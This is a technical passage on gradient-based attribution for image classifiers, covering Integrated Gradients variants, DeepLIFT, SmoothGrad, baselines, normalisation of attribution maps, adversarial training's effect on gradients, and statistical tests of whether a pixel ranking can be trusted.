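| Cosine similarity, steep part and full IG | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity, flat part and full IG | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

At a ratio of 2.5, the flat part supplies about 72 per cent of the two parts' combined absolute scores, though it accounts for a tenth of the change in output. The full IG map therefore resembles the flat part's map more than the steep part's. Moving the dividing point to 99 per cent of the change lowered the ratios to 1.6, 1.1 and 0.8, so the part of the path covering the last 1 per cent of the change still supplied a large share of the scores.

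This is possible because large gradients can leave the output flat if their positive and negative contributions cancel. In an example from Kapishnikov and colleagues, the output was almost constant from α = 0.3 onwards while the gradients remained large.

Gradients in the flat part of the path can dominate the average even when each is smaller than those in the steep part. Suppose IG uses 100 steps, with the output rising over the first 20 and staying flat over the other 80. For a pixel on the object, the gradient times the pixel's distance from the baseline is 0.01 in each steep step and 0 in each flat step. For two background pixels, this product is 0 in the steep steps, then 0.004 for one and −0.004 for the other in each flat step. These two values cancel, so the output doesn't change. But the average over the path is 0.002 for the object pixel and 0.0032 and −0.0032 for the background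 pixels, so the background pixels rank first by absolute size.

If the background values changed sign at random from step to step, they would mostly average out, leaving about 0.0004. But Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different points on the path tend to be correlated, so the background values may not average out. Adding steps doesn't help either, because the background scores are part of the exact integral.

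The choice of output makes some difference. Explaining the probability instead of the logit multiplies the gradient at each point by roughly p(1−p), where p is the probability at that point. Miglani and colleagues note that this suppresses the flat part of the path if the probability there is close to 1. If the probability levels off at 0.5 instead, the factor is largest in the flat part, which should count least.

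### Three ways to reduce the noise

Miglani and colleagues propose Split IG, which keeps only the scores from the steep part. To test it, they turned pixels grey in order of score, once from the highest and once from the lowest, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means the ranking better separates important pixels from unimportant ones. On Inception-v3 the area was 0.284 for the steep part, 0.249 for full IG and 0.157 for the flat part. Across the three networks, Split IG's area was 11 to 17 per cent larger than full IG's. Split IG's scores also changed less when the image changed slightly. The flat part did worst but still ranked pixels better than chance, so its scores aren't pure noise.

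Guided IG, the method of Kapishnikov and colleagues, takes a different path from the baseline to the input. At each step, it considers the pixels that haven't yet reached their final values and moves only the 10 per cent with the smallest absolute gradients closer to those values. A pixel gains a score only while it moves, and this schedule lets as many pixels as possible move while their gradients are small. The scores still satisfy completeness. Because each step depends on the gradients at the previous one, the steps for one image can't run in parallel.

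A path that bends freely can pass through strange images, so Guided IG can also force it back to the straight line at a number of fixed points, called anchors. The main test measured how well the scores separated pixels inside human-drawn outlines of the object from those outside, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.643 |
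| Plain gradient | 0.634 | 0.801 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 |

On photographs the unanchored version was best, but on retina scans it did worse than an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Using 20 anchors improved the results on both. The measure is higher when the scores lie on the object, even if the network relied on the background. In a second test, which revealed the highest-scoring regions and measured the network's confidence, using 20 anchors raised the result on Inception from 0.499 to 0.546.

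Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG), from Walker and colleagues, keeps the straight path but weights each gradient by how fast the output is changing at that point:

IDGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ × (df/dα) dα

Where the output is flat, the weight is zero, so the background pixels in the example above would score zero. Most of the useful points may lie in a short part of the path, so Walker and colleagues first evaluate the output at evenly spaced points, then place more gradient evaluations where the output rises fastest. For one photograph, 31 of the 50 evaluations fell in the first fifth of the path.

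They compared the methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The insertion test adds the highest-ranked pixels to a blurred image, which should quickly raise the network's confidence if the ranking is good. The deletion test blacks out those pixels, which should quickly lower it. The results for ResNet-101 were as follows.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
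| IG | 0.498 | 0.181 |
| Split IG | 0.535 | 0.148 |
| Guided IG | 0.547 | 0.155 |
| IDG | 0.592 | 0.108 |

IDG also came first on the two other networks. Part of its lead comes from the uneven spacing of the points where it evaluates the gradient. In a separate test on ResNet-101, the weighting alone raised the insertion score from 0.513 to 0.546, and adding the uneven spacing raised it to 0.586. Giving plain IG the same spacing raised the score to 0.532.

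IDG's formula doesn't support Walker and colleagues' claim that the method satisfies completeness when the output never falls along the path. The scores sum to ∫(df/dα)² dα, not the output difference. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from 0 to 2, IDG returns 2, twice the change in output. The scores are in squared units of output, so multiplying the output by 1e-5 multiplies every score by 1e-10, which leaves their order unchanged. The signs are less reliable, because on a stretch where the output falls, the weight is negative and a feature that pushes the output down gets a positive score.

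### Finite differences in DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which the earlier example of redundant features introduced, avoids both the flat region and the long path. It runs the network once on the input and once on the baseline, and records the input of each activation function in both runs, u and u′. In the backward pass it replaces the slope φ′(u) with

(φ(u) − φ(u′)) / (u − u′)

For sigmoid(10a), as a goes from 0 to 2, the sigmoid's input goes from 0 to 20 and its output from 0.5 to 1. Its average slope is therefore 0.025, compared with a slope of 2.1e-9 at 20. Multiplying the average slope by the weight of 10 and the distance of 2 gives a score of 0.5, which matches the effect of removing a.

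The ratio is undefined if u equals u′. The tangermeme guide *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* shows that this library for DNA sequence models uses the ordinary slope instead when u and u′ are less than 1e-6 apart.

DeepLIFT scores also add up to the output difference, but they depend on how the network performs its calculation. The functions

f₁ = ReLU(a − 1 − ReLU(b)) and f₂ = ReLU(ReLU(a − 1) − ReLU(b))

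have the same value for every a and b. At a = 3, b = 1, with a baseline of zero, both equal 1. DeepLIFT gives a and b scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first version and 2 and −1 for the second. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because it uses only gradients, and two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and regard its absence as a serious defect.

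The convergence delta is especially useful for DeepLIFT because it can reveal programming errors. The software needs a list of the operations that require the ratio, and treats any other operation as linear. The tangermeme guide omits one such layer on purpose. The deltas rise from about 1e-7 to between 0.66 and 1.40, but the scores still look plausible. In a sequence with a weakened version of the DNA pattern that a protein binds, only the faulty scores highlight the pattern. Captum gave no warning about the same omission.

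Rounding produces much smaller deltas. The guide reports about 1e-7 on a CPU, between 5e-6 and 9e-5 on a GPU, and about 3e-16 in float64 on either. If switching to float64 shrinks a delta like this, rounding caused it, because the switch would not change a delta caused by a missing layer.

### How far SmoothGrad's noise must reach

SmoothGrad averages gradients at noisy copies of the input, so it can recover a saturated feature only if some of the copies fall outside the flat region. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the flat region begins at x = 1. The gradient is 1 at noisy copies below x = 1 and 0 at the rest. The expected SmoothGrad score is therefore the probability that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is less than −1.

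| σ | Expected score | Chance that 50 samples all give 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.9e-7 | 99.999% |
| 0.4 | 0.006 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.02% |

The noise levels in the first two rows are 10 and 20 per cent of the distance from 0 to 2, similar to those Smilkov and colleagues recommend for images. At these levels, the method usually returns zero, as the plain gradient does. Larger noise would reach the slope, but in a real network it also produces inputs unlike anything in the training data.

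Random noise in an image is also unlikely to point towards black. If all 150,528 values of a photograph are 0.5, it lies 194 units from a black image. Noise with σ = 0.15 moves it about 58 units in total, but typically only 0.15 units towards or away from black. The noisy copies may leave the flat region somewhere else, but they don't come near the dimmed images on the steep part of IG's path.

### What the baseline hides

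IG multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, which can also change the ranking. If two pixels have the same average gradient but one differs from the baseline by 0.001 and the other by 1, the first scores a thousandth as much as the second. A pixel that equals the baseline scores exactly zero.

Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is a vector of zeros, blood sugar gets a score of zero, even though that level would be fatal. With a black baseline, IG also misses the black parts of a killer whale, just as gradient × input misses a black ball. Converting the units of the input and baseline together doesn't change these scores, because IG is affine scale invariant.

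They compare several alternative baselines for images. Setting each pixel to the allowed value farthest from its original avoids small distances, but the resulting baseline still contains a lot of information about the photograph. A blurred copy removes detail but leaves smooth areas nearly unchanged, so those areas score close to zero. Random noise avoids both problems on average, though some pixels will be close to their random values by chance. Averaging the scores over many random baselines reduces this effect.

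A random baseline must also be far enough from the input. If it is the photograph plus slight noise, the model's output for it is nearly the same as for the photograph, so the scores sum to nearly zero.

Choosing a different baseline can matter as much as choosing a better method. In Kapishnikov and colleagues' comparison with human outlines, averaging over two random baselines instead of using a black one raised IG's result on ImageNet from 0.655 to 0.689, nearly as much as switching to Guided IG with 20 anchors did. On the retina scans, using the random baselines lowered IG's result from 0.833 to 0.791.

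### Whether completeness is worth wanting

Sundararajan and colleagues defend completeness mainly for models whose output matters as a number. If a model sets an insurance premium, a customer may reasonably want the scores to account for every dollar. Completeness also guarantees sensitivity, a requirement the plain gradient violates where the function is flat.

But completeness doesn't determine how the total is divided among the features. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero, IG gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages the resulting changes in output over every order, gives each a score of ½. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective. Setting either feature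 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so IG gives x₂ a score of zero even though the output depends on it.

The effects of removal add up to 2 in this example. Someone who wants to know what each removal would do has no reason to want scores that add up to 1, because at least one of them would be wrong. Completeness also makes IG count gradients near the baseline, an input the network may never receive in practice. A user who wants to know how the network responds to real photographs may not care how it responds to a nearly black one.

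The results for the remedies also suggest that completeness does little to improve ranking. Split IG leaves out a tenth of the total and IDG does not preserve the total at all, yet both ranked pixels better than IG in the deletion tests. Completeness is more useful for judging whether a tiny score is a tiny part of the output difference, and for catching errors through the delta.

The choice between integrated gradients (IG) and removing features one at a time often depends on how much computation each needs. With a dozen features, removing each in turn takes a dozen additional runs of the network, fewer than a typical IG calculation, and measures the effect of each removal directly. With 150,528 pixel values, removal takes one run for each value, while IG scores them all with a few dozen to a few hundred gradients.

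## Normalising attributions for display and comparison

Scores of 1e-6 are invisible on a colour scale that runs from 0 to 1, so plotting software usually rescales an attribution map before drawing it. Rescaling can make the map readable, but it doesn't correct errors in the attributions.

### Five operations on one list of scores

Suppose that IG gives features A to E the scores

a = (1e-5, −5e-6, 3e-6, 2e-6, 0)

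In the table below, abs(aᵢ) is the absolute value of a score, and c is the 75th percentile of those values, 5e-6.

| Operation | Formula | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | abs(aᵢ) | 1e-5 | 5e-6 | 3e-6 | 2e-6 | 0 |
| Division by the maximum | aᵢ / maxⱼ abs(aⱼ) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Percentile clipping | max(−c, min(aᵢ, c)) / c | 1 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
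| Division by the sum | aᵢ / Σⱼ abs(aⱼ) | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Rank by size | position of abs(aᵢ) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Taking absolute values discards the signs, so B, which lowered the output, now looks like a feature that raised it. B also moves from last place to second in the ranking. The sizes and their ratios stay the same, and they are as comparable between inputs as the original scores were.

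Dividing each attribution map by its largest absolute score keeps the order, signs and ratios of the scores. It discards their overall size, because the largest score in every map becomes 1 or −1, so the strength of attributions can no longer be compared between inputs.

Clipping preserves the order of scores within the limit c but makes all scores beyond c equal in size. If score A is twice as large as score B and both exceed c, they tie after clipping. For images the usual limit is the 99th percentile, which erases the order of the top 1 per cent of pixels. A user who wants a ranking should therefore sort the scores before clipping them.

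Dividing by the sum of absolute values also preserves order, sign and ratios, and turns each score into a share of the total. Shares can be compared between inputs, but many small scores can add up and reduce the share of the large ones. If 500 pixel values on an object score 1e-3 each and the other 150,028 in the photograph score 1e-5 each, the object's share is only 25 per cent.

Replacing attributions with their ranks keeps only their order. Ranks can be compared between any two inputs with the same features, but they don't show whether one attribution is slightly larger than the next or a million times larger. Colouring a map by rank also spreads the colours evenly over the pixels, so half the pixels look fairly important even if only one matters.

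Some code instead subtracts the smallest score and divides by the range, which moves the zero point. The list above becomes 1, 0, 0.53, 0.47 and 0.33. B, the second-strongest feature, is now 0, while E, which had no effect, is 0.33. A colour scale centred on zero avoids this problem. The attribution library SignXAI produces suitable values for such a scale by clipping positive and negative scores at the same distance from zero. For scores that are all positive, *Visualizing Results*, in the documentation of the library Zennit, suggests fixing the lower end of the scale at 0, since the smallest score may be above 0.

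### Rounding errors and outliers

Suppose a gradient is exactly zero, as the gradient of the KL divergence is on an unmodified run, but the software returns rounding errors of 1e-9, −5e-10, 3e-10, 2e-10 and 0. Dividing these by their maximum would give 1, −0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The map would be identical to the one for the real effects above, which were 10,000 times larger. Clipping, dividing by the sum and ranking would also hide the difference.

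Exact zeros are safer to rescale than tiny non-zero values. In *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024), the gradient maps of networks with fully randomised weights looked blank because every value was zero. If the values had been around 1e-12, rescaling could have shown a pattern at full contrast.

Dividing by the maximum can hide most of a map when one pixel is an outlier. Suppose that one pixel of a 100-by-100 map scores 1e-3 and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1e-6. After division, none of the rest exceeds 0.001, so a colour scale with 256 steps draws them all as zero and the map shows a single dot. Clipping the scores at the 99th percentile first reduces the divisor to about 1e-6, which makes the other pixels visible.

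Captum uses a different clipping rule, which also leaves the map blank. Its plotting code sorts the absolute scores, adds them up from the smallest, and divides every score by the one at which the running total reaches 98 per cent of the full total. Here that score is the outlier, because it makes up 17 per cent of the total. The user would have to raise the clipped share from its default of 2 per cent to about 20 to avoid this. Captum also sums a pixel's scores across colour channels before taking the absolute value, so a pixel whose channels cancel appears blank.

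### Captum's 1e-5 rule

An earlier version of this code did not rescale scores if the scale factor was below 1e-5. It only issued a warning that the attributions were probably all close to 0. A user complained about this in June 2020 in issue 393 on Captum's GitHub page, which Lightrun copied as *Why not scale values when attribution values smaller than 1e-5?*. The user was studying networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, and their plain gradients were around 1e-3, but their SmoothGrad scores were around 1e-5 to 1e-6. Without rescaling, the map was essentially white. The warning didn't appear in the user's Jupyter notebook, and the user spent hours finding the cause.

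The user asked Captum's developers to drop the check or let experienced users bypass it. They changed the code in the release after version 0.2.0, according to the release notes on Safety CLI, a site that tracks software packages. The current code returns a map of zeros only if the scale factor is exactly 0. If the factor is nonzero but below 1e-5, it issues a warning that the picture may be misleading and still divides by the factor.

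The old rule had a purpose, since a blank map misleads less than a vivid map of rounding errors. But a fixed limit of 1e-5 doesn't separate rounding errors from valid small scores, because float32 stores much smaller scores just as precisely. Whether a score passes the limit also depends on the input's units. Storing pixels as values from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255 would lift a gradient of 1e-6 well above it. A threshold based on the measured noise in the scores would be more useful.

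### Why adversarial training shrinks gradients

Adversarial training repeatedly looks for a small change to each training image that raises the loss as much as possible, then trains the network on the altered image. In the most common version, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Close to the image, the loss is almost linear, so the worst change moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

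worst-case loss ≈ loss + ε × Σᵢ |∂loss/∂xᵢ|

For a photograph with 150,528 pixel values and an ε of 1/255, one brightness level, the attack raises the loss by about 0.59 if the average slope size is 1e-3, but by only 0.006 if it is 1e-5. Training to lower the worst-case loss therefore shrinks the slopes. They are small because the network responds weakly to small pixel changes, and they can still show which pixels it responds to most.

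Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a related result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. As the training set and the network grow and ε shrinks at suitable rates, the training they analyse selects, from the most accurate classifiers, one with the smallest combination of average absolute slopes and complexity. Penalties on absolute values tend to push many terms to zero, so the gradients should be sparse as well as small, with a few large slopes and many negligible ones. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, and it concerns a variant of adversarial training that matches the standard form only for certain losses.

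Their experiments used deeper networks, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Adversarial training lowered the sum of absolute slopes and raised the share of slopes below several fixed thresholds. The threshold result is weak evidence of sparsity, because shrinking every slope by the same factor would also push more of them below a threshold. But Lunk and colleagues also used Hoyer sparsity, which for a gradient g with d entries is

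Hoyer sparsity = (√d − Σᵢ|gᵢ| / √(Σᵢgᵢ²)) / (√d − 1)

This measure is 0 when all the slopes are equal in size and 1 when only one is nonzero. Multiplying all the slopes by 1e-5 doesn't change it. The measure rose with ε, so adversarial training changes the pattern of the gradients as well as their scale.

Limiting the attack's total Euclidean size, instead of the change to each pixel value, did not raise Hoyer sparsity. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) describes a similar contrast, with the per-pixel limit giving very sparse but discontinuous gradients and the Euclidean limit giving smoother, less sparse ones.

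A small gradient doesn't by itself show that a network is robust. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, estimate the smallest change to an image that would alter the predicted class as

distance ≈ minⱼ (z − zⱼ) / ‖∇z − ∇zⱼ‖

where z is the logit of the predicted class, zⱼ is a rival's logit, and the double bars denote Euclidean length. Dividing all the logits by 1,000 makes the gradients a thousand times smaller, but it also shrinks the gap between the logits, so the distance stays the same.

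### Readable maps and faithful maps

Etmann and colleagues credit *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) with noticing that gradient maps of adversarially trained networks resemble the image far more than those of ordinary networks. To measure this resemblance, they defined the alignment of an image x with its gradient:

alignment = |Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂z/∂xᵢ| / ‖∇z‖

Dividing by the gradient's length removes the effect of its scale, so alignment can be high even when the gradient is small. For a linear two-class model without a bias term, alignment equals the distance to the decision boundary.

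They then trained networks with varying penalties on the size of the loss gradient, which also makes networks more robust. Median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet, while on MNIST's handwritten digits it rose and then levelled off. For individual images, alignment and robustness were strongly correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. More robust networks therefore tend to have better-aligned maps, but the alignment for a single photograph is a poor guide to the network's robustness on it. A well-aligned map also isn't necessarily faithful to the network, since an edge detector's output resembles the photograph too.

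There is some theoretical reason to expect the gradients of robustly trained networks to point in informative directions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) shows in a simple two-class setting that robust training can turn the gradient towards the line connecting the class averages. For real images, however, the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that claims about robust networks agreeing with human vision are based mostly on pictures.

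Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) also judged their maps by eye in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*. They trained an 18-layer network on photographs of skin lesions. For each pixel, they summed the absolute gradients across the colour channels, capped the sums at the 99th percentile and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. With adversarial training, the highlighted pixels lay mostly inside the lesion, and the IG maps highlighted colour changes common in melanoma. Some maps highlighted hairs or dark regions, which the researchers count as failures. But the maps that highlighted hairs were correct if the network relied on the hairs, which only a test of the network could show.

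*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) tests both readability and faithfulness. Its faithfulness measure, ROAD, removes the highest-ranked pixels and records how far accuracy falls, so higher scores are better. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training, then for adversarial training.

| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 89.9%, 79.9% | 90.9%, 80.5% | 96.3%, 70.8% |
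| Sparsity of gradient maps (Gini index) | 0.54, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.68 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| Faithfulness of gradient maps | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.20, 0.23 | 0.13, 0.13 |
| Faithfulness of IG maps | 0.32, 0.31 | 0.42, 0.49 | 0.33, 0.40 |

Faithfulness improved in three of the six comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell slightly in two. Even the improvements are hard to interpret, because two networks can react differently to missing pixels even if their maps are equally good. The gain in readability is clearer. In a survey, 65 graduate students with computer vision experience used a five-point scale to rate whether the gradient maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. Adversarially trained networks averaged 2.99 for information, compared with 2.08 for ordinary networks, and 3.08 for trust, compared with 2.02.

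The students could judge whether a map looked sensible but not whether it described the network correctly. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* warns that these may be entirely different questions. A map from an adversarially trained network explains only that network, so it can't be used to explain the more accurate, ordinarily trained network.

### Choosing a normalisation

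For a single input, dividing the scores by the largest absolute score is usually enough. If outliers hide the other scores, the outliers can be capped at a percentile. If the features have different units, the gradients need to be standardised first.

Comparing effect strength between inputs requires one scale factor for all the maps. Suppose the IG scores for a bird's head, in log-odds, add up to 4 in one photograph and 0.04 in another. If the head is the highest-scoring region in both, dividing each photograph's region scores by their own maximum gives the head a score of 1 in both. Dividing all the region scores by 4 gives the head 1 in the first photograph and 0.01 in the second. A user who only wants to know whether the network relied on the same regions can compare shares or ranks instead.

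Even a common scale factor can mislead when gradients are compared between models. If one network's logits are ten times another's, so are its logit gradients, though both networks may always predict the same class. Shares, ranks and Hoyer sparsity are unaffected by this difference, so they work well for comparing patterns. Comparisons of how sensitive the predictions are should use the original scores and relate them to the gap between the logits, as in the distance formula. Etmann and colleagues scaled each gradient image separately in a figure comparing their most and least robust ImageNet networks. This makes the patterns easy to compare, but the images can't show which network has the smaller gradients.

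A caption can give the magnitudes that normalisation removes. For an IG map, it might read: "The log-odds of melanoma are 4.1 for the photograph and −2.0 for the baseline, a difference of 6.1. Full colour represents a score of 3e-4. The top 1 per cent of scores are clipped." Readers can then multiply the displayed values by 3e-4 to recover every score that was not clipped. The difference of 6.1 is the total change in log-odds that the scores are meant to explain.

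A reader who has the output difference can also check completeness. The five scores at the start of this section add up to 1e-5. They are complete if the output differs from the baseline output by 1e-5, but they account for almost none of the difference if it is 2. The normalised map would look the same in both cases, so a reader can't check completeness from it alone.

For a plain gradient, the caption should give the chosen output and its value, the scale factor, and the units of the input.

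## Testing whether a ranking can be read

As the trouble with Captum's 1e-5 rule illustrates, no absolute cut-off separates readable attributions from unreadable ones, because the size of a score doesn't show whether it is correct. Instead, the user has to answer three questions about a ranking, each with its own test, because a ranking can pass one test and fail another.

| Question | Test | Example of a failure |
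|---|---|---|
| Are the scores accurate? | Repeat the calculation, and run it in float64 | Float32 ranks the gazelle's legs above its horns |
| Do they depend on what the network learned? | Randomise the weights, or retrain | A method draws nearly the same map for a random network |
| Do they predict the effect of removing features? | Remove top-ranked features and random ones | The exact gradient ranks a saturated feature last |

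### Measuring the noise floor

To estimate the noise floor, the user repeats the calculation, changing only random choices that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the noise samples in SmoothGrad or the random baselines in IG. The standard deviation of a feature's scores across the runs is its spread, s.

If two features have independent, roughly normal errors with the same spread, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. Chance alone produces a difference of more than 1.96 standard deviations only 5 per cent of the time, so the user can order the features if

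gap > 1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.8s

When the two scores have different spreads, s₁ and s₂, √2 × s becomes √(s₁² + s₂²). If each reported score is the average of n runs, the required gap shrinks by a factor of √n.

Suppose features A, B and C score 8e-9, 6e-9 and 5.5e-9, each with a spread of 5e-10. The required gap is 1.4e-9. A leads B by 2e-9, which is enough, but B leads C by only 5e-10. The user can therefore rank A first but can't order B and C. Scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.55 with a spread of 0.05 would lead to the same conclusion.

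Errors in different features' scores often aren't independent, because each run uses the same noise samples or baselines for every feature. If one run raises all the scores by the same amount, every score's spread grows but the gaps between scores stay the same. It is safer to calculate the gap in each run and measure how much it varies. For a ranking by absolute size, it is better to average the signed scores before taking absolute values, because the absolute values of pure noise average about 0.8s instead of zero.

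Repeating a run can't reveal an error that is the same every time. A plain gradient is often identical on every run, so its spread is zero even if float32 has rounded a probability to 1 and reversed the ranking. The user therefore also needs a run in float64 and, for IG, one with several times as many steps. *XU-RS* (2026), which attributes a language model's uncertainty to the words of its prompt, varies the sample counts and random seeds, and also runs IG in float32 with increasing numbers of steps.

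Switching from a black baseline to a blurred one changes what IG measures, so the resulting differences aren't noise. A ranking that stays the same after the switch holds for both baselines, but one that changes should be reported with its baseline. Adding noise to the input also changes what is measured, because the gradient is then computed at a different point. In *SAM* (2020), the rank correlation between gradient maps before and after adding such noise was about 36 times as high for adversarially trained classifiers as for ordinary ones. An ordinary network's map can be accurate for one photograph but a poor guide to a nearly identical one.

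### Correcting for many comparisons

Ten features form 45 pairs. If all ten had the same true score, a 5 per cent error rate would produce about two false orderings on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of pairs, which raises the required gap:

| Features | Pairs | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.8s |
| 10 | 45 | 4.6s |
| 100 | 4,950 | 6.2s |
| 150,528 | 11 billion | 9.8s |

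The last figure assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution even at extremes that no realistic number of runs could check.

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) avoids this correction by testing the ranking from the top down. The procedure compares the first feature with all those below it, then does the same for the second, and stops at the first feature it can't separate from those below. If the errors are independent, normal and unbiased, with known spreads, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that every position above the stopping point is correct.

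If all the spreads are equal, the formula reduces to the 2.8s rule for each neighbouring pair, however many features there are. A user with 150,528 pixel values can therefore read down the ranking until the first gap smaller than 2.8s. Another version of the test checks only whether the top K features are the right set, regardless of their order.

Partial rankings can take other forms. *Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2023) gives each feature a range of possible ranks. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) uses tiers, so two features can both rank above a third without an order between them.

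Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run an attribution method 50 times and measure the distance between the features' score distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. They report how far down from the top of the ranking the features stay at least a chosen distance apart. For normal distributions with equal spreads, a gap of 2.8s corresponds to a distance of about 0.91. More runs reduce the error of an average but don't increase this distance, because it describes how repeatable a single run is.

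On two of the four datasets, neighbouring features had a distance of 1 under SHAP, a method that averages each feature's effect over many combinations of the others. SHAP's scores on these datasets were almost identical on every run. A plain gradient involves no random choices, so it would do equally well on this test even if its ranking were wrong.

### Randomising the network

An accurate attribution can still reflect the photograph more than the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing the learned weights of the image classifier Inception v3 with random numbers, starting at the output and working back through 17 blocks of layers. After each block, the paper compared the new attribution maps with the originals. It also tested smaller networks that classify digits and clothing. One of its measures was rank correlation,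 which ignores the overall size of the scores.

Randomising the network's weights changed the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps, as it should. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, produced almost the same maps even after the whole network was randomised.

For gradient × input and IG, the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. But the correlation of the absolute values stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible. Adebayo and colleagues explain that multiplying by the input copies its structure into the map. Sorting pixels by the absolute value of gradient × input may therefore rank them mostly by brightness. Comparing this ranking with one based only on each pixel's distance from the baseline would show how much the network adds.

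In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95 per cent. These networks had memorised the images and did no better than guessing on new ones. Their gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed greatly from those of normally trained networks. In the gradient × input and IG maps, the signs changed but the digits remained visible. Sarpong and Commey list these two methods as passing both tests, without mentioning this difference between signed and absolute scores.

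The outcome also depends on the images and on how the researchers randomise the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation was among the methods that passed on these images. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results varied with the randomisation technique. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses the test, but only alongside others. A ranking that doesn't change when the weights are randomised can't explain what the network learned, but one that does change may still be wrong.

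### Networks trained from different starting points

Two networks can have the same design, training data and accuracy but different attributions. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of an 18-layer network on ten classes of ImageNet photographs, each from different random weights. The copies reached accuracies of 87.4 to 89.1 per cent. For each photograph, the researchers calculated every pixel's average score μ and standard deviation σ across the networks, and combined them into a signal-to-noise ratio:

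signal-to-noise ratio = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

Both lengths are computed over all the pixels. A ratio below 1 means the variation between networks is larger than the pattern they share. The ranges below cover three network designs and two datasets.

| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.25–0.42 |
| Plain gradient of the logit | 0.44–0.59 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.45–0.98 |
| IG | 0.58–0.74 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.47–0.88 |
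| Grad-CAM, top layer | 0.82–3.17 |

Averaging over n networks raises the ratio by a factor of √n, or about 5.5 for 30 networks. Many pixels would still be impossible to order, because the 2.8s rule requires a gap of about 0.5s between two averages over 30 networks, and at a ratio of 0.59 a pixel's average score is typically only about 0.59s in size.

The starting weights were only part of the cause. When Woerl and her co-authors gave every copy the same starting weights, so that only the random choices during training differed, the ratio rose from 0.69 to just 0.83.

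This variation is noise only if the user wants to learn about the data. A pathologist who asks which features of a tissue sample predict tumour growth needs an answer that doesn't change with the random seed. If a hospital asks why its own network flagged a patient, attributions from 29 other networks are irrelevant, because those networks may use different features. Woerl and colleagues also stress that the variation doesn't make any single attribution wrong.

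### Whether larger gradients mark more relevant pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind ranking pixels by gradient. Their measure, DiffROAR, extends an earlier test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They ranked each image's pixels by the size of the gradient and made two new datasets. One kept only the top k per cent of each image's pixels, the other only the bottom k per cent, and both set the remaining pixels to zero. They then trained a new network on each and compared accuracies:

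DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k per cent − accuracy with the bottom k per cent

A random ranking has an average DiffROAR score of 0, and a good ranking scores above 0. The gradients of a small network trained on photographs of house numbers scored above 0. On images of clothing, a similar network's gradients mostly did no better than a random ranking. For larger residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever the datasets kept less than 40 per cent of the pixels, which means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. The gradients of adversarially trained networks scored above 0 on all four datasets.

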